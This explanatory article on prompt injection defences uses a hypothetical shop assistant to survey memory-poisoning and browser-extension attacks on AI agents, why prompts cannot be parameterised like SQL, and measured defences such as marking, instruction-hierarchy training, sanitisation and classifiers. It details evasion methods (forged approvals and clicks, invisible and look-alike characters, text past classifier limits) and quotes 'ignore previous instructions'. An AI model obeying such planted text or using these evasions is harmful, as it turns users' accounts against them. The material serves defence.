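The delay makes the attack hard to trace. If the shop's assistant remembered which card Dana prefers for refunds, a forged entry in March could redirect a refund in May. In May her session would be valid, the order would be hers, and she would have typed the request herself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that the entry can be a fabricated fact or a false preference instead of an instruction, which a filter that looks for commands would miss.

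The closest reported counterpart came from the security company LayerX, which said in October 2025 that a forged request could write instructions into ChatGPT's memory, and that these would then apply on every browser and device where the account was used. In its demonstration, a user later asked ChatGPT for some code, and the result included lines that fetched a program from the attacker's server. ChatGPT gave a warning that was easy to miss. LayerX thought users of OpenAI's Atlas browser were especially exposed, partly because Atlas keeps them logged in to ChatGPT by default.

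LayerX told OpenAI about the flaw but did not publish the technical details, and its report does not mention a fix. The case makes the constructed scenario more plausible, but outsiders cannot tell from it which check was missing.

### Scripts that run inside the page

Many browser extensions, which are small programs that add features to a browser, can run scripts in the pages a user opens. LayerX found that even extensions without special permissions could read and change the text in the prompt box of AI tools, according to the forum summary *Top AI Tools Exposed to "Man‑in‑the‑Prompt" Browser Extension Attack*. If an extension changed Dana's message before she pressed Send, the altered text would reach the shop from the shop's own page, with her cookie and a valid anti-forgery token.

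Several documented cases involve Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension that lets its model Claude act in a browser where the user is logged in to websites. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports a flaw that let any website silently send prompts to the extension, which had more than three million users. Anthropic patched it.

In May 2026, LayerX described a vulnerability it called ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome accepted messages from any script running on the claude.ai website, without checking whose script it was. Another extension could therefore run a script there and send Claude any prompt. LayerX used this to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email from the user's account and copy code from a private repository. Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX could send the approvals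 through the same channel.

Anthropic responded on 6 May with an approval step in a side panel that other extensions could not click. LayerX found that the step had no effect if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, and that a malicious extension could also start a session in which Claude behaved as if that mode were on.

Anthropic also replaced free-form prompts from outside with a list of nine fixed tasks. After that change, another company, Manifold Security, found that a different browser extension could start these tasks by forging a user's click (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic's extension started a task when the user clicked a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check this mark. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. By default, the user still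 had to approve a task before Claude read anything, but with "Act without asking" on, the task ran silently.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News unpacked the July version and found the flaw still unpatched as of 14 July. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says that the list of tasks had changed "what could be asked, but not who could ask it". The shop's fixed codes for links would have the same limit.

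Manifold proposes rejecting clicks that a script produced. That would stop this attack, but even a real click doesn't prove what the user intended, since an extension that can rewrite a page can also change the label on a button.

Paying customers could already use the extension in beta when Anthropic later made it generally available and added a different kind of check. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request and blocks actions that do not match. With this and other safeguards in place, no test attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

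Those tests are good evidence about instructions hidden in web pages and emails, but much weaker evidence about forged clicks. If another extension forges the request to read Gmail, reading Gmail matches the request, so the classifier would probably allow it. The approval box may not help either, because Claude now approves actions it judges safe unless the user switches this off. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the forged click, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company has fixed the problem.

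An attacker can also send a forged request from one computer to another through an account signed in on both. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which runs commands on the user's computer. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on another computer signed in to the same account, so a malicious extension on an employee's home computer could run code on her work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argued in November 2026 that other Claude features share the design.

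The shop does not control Dana's browser, so it has little defence against a malicious extension there, but it can ask for confirmation outside the browser. Before refunding to a new card, it can send a code to her phone in a message that names the amount and the card. An extension on her laptop then cannot complete the refund alone.

### Stolen accounts and what they leave behind

A thief who has Dana's password can pass every check on where a request came from, because he uses the shop's own page, his requests carry valid tokens, and he types and clicks like any other customer. The shop can ask for proof of identity again before it sends a refund to a new card. Asking for the password will stop a thief who has only the session cookie, but stopping one who has the password requires a second test, such as a code sent to Dana's phone.

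When Dana discovers the theft, she will probably change her password, and the shop can end every open session. Neither step removes what the thief told the assistant to remember. Varonis demonstrated this persistence in its CoSnitch research, using a separate flaw. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text in the page could write an entry to Copilot's memory, while the user saw only a normal summary. The entry remained after the user changed passwords and ended all sessions, until the user deleted it by hand. An operator that helps customers recover stolen accounts should therefore review the assistant's memory too.

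### Checks on what an assistant remembers

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that applications protect memory writes with anti-forgery tokens, origin checks and cookie restrictions, and ask the user to confirm any entry that could have serious effects. The ClaudeBleed case shows that this confirmation also needs protection. LayerX advises tying each approval to one specific action and accepting it only once, so that a general "yes" cannot be used to authorise something else. The request should also show the exact text of the entry where scripts on the page cannot change it.

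Customers who have to approve every remembered detail, even a shoe size, will soon stop reading the requests, so it makes sense to reserve confirmation for entries about things like payments and addresses. Even then, a false fact can look trivial when it arrives. Microsoft lets users view and delete their memories, which helps with cleanup, but only if they suspect something is wrong. Microsoft itself warns that users may not realise that anyone has tampered with their assistant.

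The application can also keep provenance labels, which record where each memory came from. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that it distinguish entries the user approved from those it picked up in passing. Such labels would help with uploaded files and summarised web pages, where the application knows that it is reading outside material. They would help less with extensions, because the application would label text that a script puts in the chat box as "typed by the user".

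The model may ignore even a correct label. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore also want applications to prevent memories from overriding transaction decisions or tool limits. For refunds, the shop can do this in ordinary code. If the refund tool always takes the card from the original payment record, a false memory about Dana's preferred card might make the assistant misinform her, but it could not send the refund to a different card.

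## Why prompts cannot be separated from data as SQL queries can

The shop could leave more decisions to its assistant if the model could reliably distinguish the shop's instructions from everyone else's text. Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers found a fix that works for any input.

### SQL injection on the order form

The shop's website also has an order page that uses no AI. Dana types an order number, and the server builds a database query by pasting her text between two quotation marks:

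`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 812 AND order_no = '4417'`

This asks for every row in the orders table that belongs to customer 812, which is Dana's account, and has the order number 4417. Only the quotation marks show the database where her text begins and ends. An attack goes as follows:

1. Instead of a number, Dana types a quotation mark, the word OR, a condition that is true of every order, and a symbol that makes the database ignore the rest of the line.
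2. The server pastes all of this into the query.
3. The database treats her quotation mark as the end of the order number, and the words after it as part of the command.
4. The command now asks for orders that match Dana's account and an empty order number, or that satisfy a condition every order satisfies. The page shows her the whole order book.

Escaping her quotation mark would stop this, but programmers would have to remember to do it in every query. A parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement, removes the need:

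`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND order_no = ?`

The server first sends this text to the database, which parses it and fixes its structure as a search with two comparisons joined by AND. The server then sends the two values separately. If Dana types the same attack, the database looks for an order whose number is that entire string and finds none, so the system doesn't have to recognise the attack or guess what she meant.

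The protection covers only the structure of the query. The server must still take the customer number from Dana's session, not from anything she submits.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) places SQL injection in a family of attacks on systems that send commands and data through one channel. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line, so a caller who played that tone into the handset could make free calls. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by sending signals and voices through separate channels.

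### The same request to a model

Suppose Dana asks the assistant where order 4417 is and adds a sentence telling it to disregard the refund rule. The application inserts her message into a template, and the model processes the system prompt and the message together each time it produces a token. Although inserting the message resembles filling in a placeholder in an SQL query, the model has not parsed the system prompt into a fixed plan before the message arrives.

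The mixing happens in a step called attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and at each layer it updates every position with a weighted sum of contributions from that position and earlier ones. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum into two parts. In simplified form:

update = Σ (weight × contribution) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × contribution) over untrusted tokens

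When the model begins a tool call, both parts affect the result. Forcing the weights on Dana's tokens to zero would stop her from influencing the call, but then the assistant could not tell which order she was asking about.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection, because language models do not separate instructions from data. In a database, instructions are things the engine does and data is what it stores or uses in a query, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only ever predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to prefer instructions are all attempts to add the missing distinction.

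The post suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they should assume that confusion will sometimes happen and limit the harm it can do. If an operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a model may be unsuitable. David C also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL, and it took a decade of breaches to bring about better defaults.

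### How far the comparison holds

Prompt injection and SQL injection both arise because a program joins its own commands to a stranger's text, and the component that receives them can treat that text as commands. Blocking known attack phrases therefore works badly, since an attacker can always find another wording.

It misleads developers who take it to mean that they only have to apply a standard fix. It also hides a difference in what the outside text is for. On the order form, the programmer has already chosen to run a search, so Dana's text never needs to choose the command. In the chat window, her text is supposed to determine whether the assistant looks up an order, starts a refund or explains the returns policy. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would help with a planted product review, but Dana's own message would have to sit at least partly on the instruction side.

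The NCSC argument describes current models well but is weaker as a prediction about future ones. Computer memory does not inherently distinguish programs from data either. It stores both as numbers, and attackers used this for years to make processors run data as code. Chip designers later added a flag that marks areas of memory as non-executable. David C mentions a related feature that tags memory with its purpose. So the lack of a distinction between instructions and data in current models does not show that nobody can build one in.

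Pant and colleagues try to close this gap with a proof. They ask that a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse or call a tool, depend only on what an untrusted message means and not on how the sender encodes it. If u and u′ are two versions of a message with the same meaning, and s is the system prompt, then:

control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

The argument has three parts. First, a model that infers a token's source from its internal representation will make errors at a rate of at least ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Some errors are therefore unavoidable unless the representations never overlap. Second, attention allows untrusted text to influence control decisions. Third, a message has unlimited possible encodings but training covers only finitely many, so good behaviour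 in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The last part of Pant and colleagues' argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one they state. It shows that finite training cannot certify a model, but not that the model must fail on some untrained encoding, as they conclude. For example, a model that refused every request would be useless, but it would satisfy their condition. The weaker conclusion still matters to an operator, because it means that no number of passed tests can give the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

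The result also has explicit exceptions for designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks joined by a restricted connection, make certain attention paths impossible, or leave control decisions to a program outside the model.

### Reserved tokens protect only the markup

One part of a prompt, the boundaries between messages, can be protected as exactly as an SQL query. If a user could type the special tokens of a chat template, they could end their own message and begin a false system message. The software that builds the prompt can prevent this because the list of special tokens is short and known.

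Chen and colleagues' StruQ system reserves special tokens to separate the prompt from the data. A filter deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats until nothing changes, because removing one marker can join the halves of another. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same lead author, likewise assumes that a well-written library will stop any message from breaking out of its assigned role.

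This filtering works like escaping in SQL, but it achieves less. A database gives special meaning to only a few characters, so escaping them prevents text from changing the command, whereas a model can respond to anything in the text. Chen and colleagues found that imitation markers made with two ordinary hash signs were somewhat effective as attacks, and added them to the filter. They could not list every string that a model might treat as a new turn in the conversation.

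In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models internally represent the source of text. They wrapped each of several passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its reply. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

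They then gave the model, gpt-oss-20b, a conversation about gardening. With correct markers, the classifier identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. When they wrapped the entire conversation in user markers, the average was still 85%. A wider test on four models also showed that style had far more effect than markers. Messages in the style of a user kept a "user" score of 76–88% even inside tool markers, and their "tool" score never exceeded 20%.

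This score also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests. Rewriting that reasoning in a different style, with the argument unchanged, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. They probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish roles better. But the finding explains how a model can misidentify the source of text even when the application protects its markers completely.

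### Marking the data

If markers at the edges of a text are too weak, the application can mark the text throughout. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft tested three ways to mark outside text in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts symbols before and after the text. Datamarking also replaces every space in it with an unusual character. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

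They tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attack success rate was about 60%. Delimiting roughly halved it, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. In question answering, the attack success rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 still performed well. All the attacks were variations on one simple request, and the models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well these methods would stop a determined attacker today.

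Hines and colleagues say they do not know why marking helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested inserting a marker every eight characters in emails and found that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, which made the model less likely to respond to them. If so, marking helps more by disrupting familiar wordings than by showing the model where text came from, and according to the paper, it will probably work poorly against attacks in some languages.

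A fixed marker also has the weakness that an attacker may learn it. Hines and colleagues suggest generating a new one for each request. With k characters drawn from a set of N, the attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose a pair of separators at random from a list of n for each request. They calculate an attacker's chance of success as:

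P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

Here p is the average chance that an attack works even though the attacker guessed the wrong separators. With 100 separators and p at 5%, P is 5.95%. Adding separators can make the guessing term arbitrarily small, but P then approaches p, not zero. A parameterised query has no equivalent of p, because the database never interprets a value as a command, whatever the value contains.

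Wang and colleagues tested 1,200 attack samples on an agent that summarised text. The attack success rate was 1.83% for GPT-3.5, 1.92% for GPT-4, 4.28% for DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% for Llama 3. Long separators worked better than short ones, the word "BEGIN" helped, and emoji separators never brought the attack success rate below 10%. A parser would treat all these separators alike once they were defined, so the model's sensitivity to their appearance suggests that they act as hints.

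In *LTBD*, published in October, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) train the separators instead of choosing them. They add four new tokens to mark the beginning and end of the instructions and of the data. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent these tokens. Half the training examples are clean and many of the others contain a planted instruction, but the target is always the answer the model gave to the clean version.

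On four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate was zero on one benchmark, 1.57–2.04% on another, 0.11–0.19% on a third and 1.82–12.73% on a fourth. On Llama 3.1, in a version with simpler training, placing all the tokens at the front instead of at the boundaries raised the success rate on the first benchmark from 0.48% to 23.08%. This is better evidence of a learned boundary than the results for hand-written markers.

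Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who know the defence, and report a worst result of 0.48%. But the test used the same five patterns of forged separators as the training. It shows that the model learned to ignore those patterns, but not how it would respond to an attack designed around what it had learned.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can also train the whole model to respect the boundary. Chen and colleagues trained StruQ's model on ordinary examples of instructions and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged and planted a second instruction in the data of most of the rest. The correct answer was always a response to the real instruction only.

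With this training and the filter, hand-written attacks on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded at most 2% of the time, whereas the strongest had succeeded 96% of the time on the undefended models. The models lost little or no quality on ordinary tasks. Attacks optimised by computer for each example succeeded much more often. One method, which uses a second language model to write the attacks, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Another, which uses the model's internal gradients, succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

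*SecAlign* (2024) adds a negative example. For each input x with a planted instruction, training makes the model prefer a secure answer, y₊, over the answer that the attacker wants, y₋. It minimises this quantity:

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the comparison. The quantity falls as the secure answer becomes more likely and the attacker's answer less likely, relative to the original model.

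When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied this method to a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, they found that it could learn to ignore the last instruction in its input, because the planted instruction had always come at the end of the data. On AgentDojo, where the last instruction is often the user's genuine request, the model sometimes produced no output. Meta-SecAlign therefore puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. With training otherwise the same, this change raised the share of legitimate AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. The attack success rate on AgentDojo was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

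Both versions of the model resisted the attacks well, so the security figures alone would not have revealed that one of them was relying on position. Chen and colleagues also assume in their threat model that the user is honest, and they exclude direct injection, so the shop could not expect Meta-SecAlign to stop Dana from arguing with the refund rule.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy does cover users. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank system messages above developer messages, then user messages, then tool results. They define the rule with sets. Let B be the set of responses that the higher ranks allow, and C the set that the next instruction asks for:

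new B = B ∩ C if any response is in both sets; otherwise B stays as it was

If the system prompt limits the assistant to the shop's business and Dana asks for a cheesecake recipe, no response satisfies both, so the assistant ignores her request. But if a planted product review contains an instruction to answer in rhyme, a rhyming answer about a cake tin satisfies both the system prompt and the customer's question, so the rule as written would allow the assistant to follow the instruction. The hierarchy resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't establish that a text contains no instructions. StruQ's rule is closer to a parameterised query in this respect, because under it nothing in the data counts as an instruction to follow.

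Guo and colleagues train a model on the hierarchy using simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model writes a message, tests it against the current version of the model in training, and revises it. The model in training then earns a reward for following the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks look forbidden but are harmless, and refusing those counts as a failure.

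Guo and colleagues found that this training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded in 11.7% of their assignments, down from 36.2%. The trained model did slightly worse on ordinary requests, beating an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%. For the shop, this is useful evidence that training can make direct injection harder, though some attacks still succeed.

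Other work extends the ranking or finds faults in it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to the user's request and too little to the system prompt.

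*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports that the order can even reverse, so that a model trusts tool results more than it should. The paper speculates that this happens because tool results in training are usually right. Search results and program output are often better evidence about the world than a user's opinion. A model therefore has to learn that a tool result can be reliable about facts but have no authority to give instructions, a distinction that a single ranking does not express.

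### Carrying the source through the network

All of these methods leave the model to infer a text's source from the text and its markers. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, September 2026) describes a method that gives the model the source directly. The application labels every token with a number: 0 for the operator, 1 for the model's own output, 2 for the user and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content. An attacker cannot change a token's label by anything they type.

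The label affects the network in two places. At the input, the model adds a learned list of numbers for the label to the one for the token. In attention, it adds a learned term, B, to the score that determines how much one token draws on another:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(label of i, label of j)

The first term is the usual attention score, which depends on the content of the two tokens. Before the final stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set B to a large negative number wherever the user's text or the model's output would attend to untrusted text. Attention converts scores into weights exponentially, so a large negative B makes the weight almost zero.

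On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 32.5% to 0.69% on a test similar to the training data, and was at most 0.03% on three unfamiliar datasets. Attacks optimised with full knowledge of the model succeeded 1.44% and 1.56% of the time, compared with about half the time on the undefended model. When Zhang and colleagues set B to zero after training, the success rate on the first test rose to 72%, so most of the protection came from the attention term. On ordinary requests, the Llama model performed about as well as the original, but a Mistral model did somewhat worse.

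These figures are among the best for any of the methods, but they are hard to apply because of how the team labelled its data. In the training examples, and in the test similar to them, only the planted instruction was labelled untrusted, while the document around it counted as trusted. A real application would have to label a whole web page as untrusted because it can't identify which sentence is the attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design then suppresses legitimate content in the page just as strongly. Protecting the shop's assistant from malicious reviews this way would leave it hardly able to use honest ones.

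Making the term infinitely negative would guarantee that untrusted text could not affect the output, but so would deleting the text. A finite term lets some information through, and nothing in the design ensures that only facts get through and not commands. The method also treats Dana's messages as trusted text, so it offers no protection against direct injection.

### What would count as a parameterised prompt

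A parameterised query prevents a value from changing the command, whatever the value is, while still letting the database use it. Reserved tokens only prevent the data from changing the markup. Marking and training keep the text usable, but their protection is measured by the success rate of particular attacks, which can rise when attackers adapt to the defence. Complete masking stops every command, but the model can no longer use the data.

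For outside content, a result would need two properties to change this picture. First, an application could label whole documents as untrusted, without knowing where any attack was, and the model would still answer questions from them. Second, the design itself would guarantee that no wording in those documents could change which tool the model called or any argument that the operator had protected. The exceptions that Pant and colleagues list, such as separate networks with a narrow connection between them, suggest where to look. A defense that skilled attackers very rarely beat in tests would help operators, but it would not provide this guarantee.

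Even that wouldn't address Dana's own messages, which are supposed to influence what the assistant does. The closest case in SQL is a website that lets customers write their own queries. Parameters don't help there, because the customer supplies the command as well as the values. The operator has to decide which tables each customer's account can read and change, and have the database enforce those limits.

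## Validating and sanitising prompts

The shop cannot guarantee how its assistant will respond to a message, but it can check the message first. Ordinary code can check the message's form exactly, including its length, its characters and the type of any attached file. Checks on meaning, such as whether the message is an attack or asks for something outside the assistant's job, give only an estimate, so the shop has to decide how many honest customers it is willing to inconvenience to stop an attacker.

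### Checks of form

The server should check message length first, because every later check takes more computation on a long message. A limit of 2,000 characters leaves plenty of room for a complaint about a parcel and caps the computation one message can use. A limit can also ensure that later filters process the whole message. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers that detect prompt injection, which could process between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. Most ignored anything beyond that, so an attacker could put an instruction after the cutoff, where only the assistant would process it. To prevent this, the server has to measure length in the filter's own tokens, since the same number of characters can produce far more tokens in some scripts than in English.

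A rate limit caps how many messages an account can send in a given time. At 20 messages an hour, an attacker with one account gets at most 480 tries a day. This makes trial and error slower and easier to notice, but it doesn't help the shop judge any single message, and the attacker can open more accounts.

If customers can upload a photograph of a damaged parcel, the server should check the file's size and determine its type from its contents rather than its name, since anyone can rename a document "parcel.jpg". Most file formats begin with a characteristic sequence of bytes. A stricter method is to decode the image and save a fresh copy without comments and other extra data. The server should also cap the decoded size, because a small compressed file can expand into an enormous one. These checks confirm that the upload is a picture of limited size, but the picture may still show a written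 instruction.

Text needs a similar clean-up. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often allows several ways to write what looks like the same text. An é can be one character, or a plain e followed by an accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form. One version, called NFKC, also turns the wide digits used in Japanese text into ordinary ones, so an order number typed either way becomes 4417. This is a kind of canonicalisation, so it has to come before the other checks on the text. The server should then measure the length again, because normalisation can make text longer (one Arabic ligature expands to 18 characters).

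NFKC normalisation does not merge letters from different alphabets. The Cyrillic а looks like the Latin a but remains a separate character, so an attacker can use it to get a blocked word past a word list. Tables of look-alike letters exist, but a shop with Russian customers cannot use them to convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones without garbling those customers' messages.

Unicode also has invisible characters. One block of them mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters, so a message can contain a whole sentence that the model receives but a person cannot see. The shop can remove that block and lose little more than a few flag emoji. The invisible characters that control how letters join need more care, because Persian, Hindi and many emoji rely on them. After this step, the message is guaranteed to contain none of the characters on the server's removal list.

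Developers can also train a detector to recognise such disguises. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on 405 attacks that used look-alike letters, zero-width characters or digits in place of letters. Three detectors whose training included these tricks caught about 97–99% of the attacks. That result does not extend to new tricks, whereas removing a character works however an attacker uses it.

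The strictest way to control the form of a request is to have users choose from fixed options instead of writing prose. For a refund, the chat window could show Dana a menu of her recent orders and then a menu of reasons, and the server would accept only the values it had offered. With six orders and three reasons, there are 18 possible requests, and the shop can test them all. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) discusses limiting a model to pre-approved inputs and outputs, and warns that this makes it less useful. The menu also can't establish that the parcel is really missing. If the form ends with an "Anything else?" box that feeds the assistant, the shop would still have to check prose.

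### Why there is no equivalent test for meaning

The shop's order numbers have four digits, so a one-line rule can accept everything in that format and reject everything else. No such rule describes an acceptable request, because customers ask about parcels in many languages, with spelling mistakes, and sometimes in the middle of a longer story.

The same words can also be legitimate from one person and hostile from another. In Siu and colleagues' example, an internal auditor may ask a pricing question that a customer may not. A filter that receives only the message cannot tell these requests apart. The operator can also give the filter the system prompt and the account's role, but not the sender's reasons.

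A user can split a harmful request into messages that are each unobjectionable. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for harmless pieces of a program in separate conversations and assembles them into ransomware. A customer of the shop could ask in one chat how long the carrier takes to correct a mistaken record, and in another how large a refund must be before a member of staff reviews it. Both questions are reasonable, but together the answers help someone plan a false claim.

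### Deny-lists

A deny-list rejects any message that contains certain words or patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions". It is fast, and staff can see exactly why it blocked something. But an attacker only needs a wording that isn't on the list. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different strings of 50 tokens. They collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from public datasets, but a list of all of them would still miss a simple paraphrase. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built an automated attacker that found that the words "system prompt" triggered a block but "prompt instructions" did not.

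Shire and Kim measured a deny-list with patterns for overriding instructions, extracting the system prompt, role-play and encoded text. On 3,918 test prompts, just over half of them attacks, it caught 3.5% of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless prompts. They then tried it on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and prompt design, and it flagged 22.9% of them. They included the list as a minimal baseline, and a more careful one would probably do better, but any list of words will still miss some attacks and flag some harmless prompts. A customer who writes "ignore my previous message, I meant order 4418" uses much the same words as an attacker. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks how not to "bomb the test".

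### Topic restrictions

An operator can instead describe what the assistant is for and have it decline everything else. This is closer to an allow-list, but a model has to decide what falls within the description.

The simplest way to keep an assistant on topic is to put the restriction in the system prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OffTopicEval* with 21 purpose-built assistants, running each on 20 open-weight models. They asked the assistants exam questions unrelated to their jobs, first in plain form and then after another model had rewritten them to look relevant. For a shop's assistant, a disguised question might be a chemistry problem set in a story about a late parcel of textbooks. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 71% of the disguised ones.

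Some models that refused more of the disguised questions also refused more legitimate ones. In English, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions and 27% of the legitimate ones. Llama 3.3 refused fewer than 1% of legitimate questions, but only 4% of the disguised ones. Prompts that directed the models back to their instructions improved results, by as much as 41% for Llama 3.3. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

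Another option is to run a separate check before the assistant does any work. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a service for scientists who submit protein structures, in which a small model call first sorts messages into on-topic and off-topic. The service turns away off-topic messages such as sales pitches and job applications. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) gives error rates for a similar check on ordinary questions with no attacker involved. The classifier recognised 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope questions and wrongly excluded 96 of 4,500 in-scope ones, or about 2%. For example, it mistook "sorry i missed that" for an apology when the user wanted the last answer repeated.

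A topic check would stop Dana from using the shop's assistant to plan her holiday. It would do little to stop someone from persuading the assistant to ignore its refund rule, because refunds are part of the shop's business.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to score each message, and flags those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate messages.

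On test prompts similar to its training data, the best classifier that Shire and Kim trained caught at least 96% of attacks of each type and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless prompts. It wrongly flagged 31% of another 872 harmless prompts, which were selected from public collections because they touched on subjects such as security or instructions to a model.

A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept the classifier's overall accuracy high, and it still flagged at least 23% of the 872 prompts. It also made its mistakes with high confidence. In one training run, about a third of all the harmless security-related prompts scored above 0.9 out of 1, and few scores fell in the middle. Extra training on harmless prompts that Shire and Kim wrote nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but not on the public ones. The false alarm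 rate may be much lower for a business that gets few messages about security, such as a shop that sells cake tins, but a shop that sells network equipment should test a filter on its own customers' questions before relying on it.

Operators can also run classifiers on what a tool returns, such as a product page or review. Liu tested this on two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. τ-bench includes customer service for an online retailer, and Liu planted instructions in product names, which a marketplace seller could control. Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless tool results. At that setting, a classifier called PIGuard caught 53% of the attacks in τ-bench and 2% in AgentDojo. It caught 95% in a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but its training data included 1,116 examples from that benchmark.

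At their default thresholds, the fifteen classifiers flagged from none to over 90% of harmless tool results. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. The best classifier, Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench with almost no false alarms, but only 38% in the benchmark of emails, tables and code. Liu calls all these detection rates upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker could adapt to the classifier.

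### A second model as judge

An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text is an attack. Unlike most classifiers, the model can take context into account. Liu gave two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the models detected 54–78% of the attacks in the two sets of agent tasks, fewer than the best classifiers did. On the emails, tables and code, one model detected 15% and the other 8%.

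The judges' performance depended heavily on the type of attack. One judge caught over 60% of the attacks planted in code, but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu asked the judge about unwanted actions, which may explain part of the gap. A larger model or a broader question might do better, but with more computing and perhaps more false alarms.

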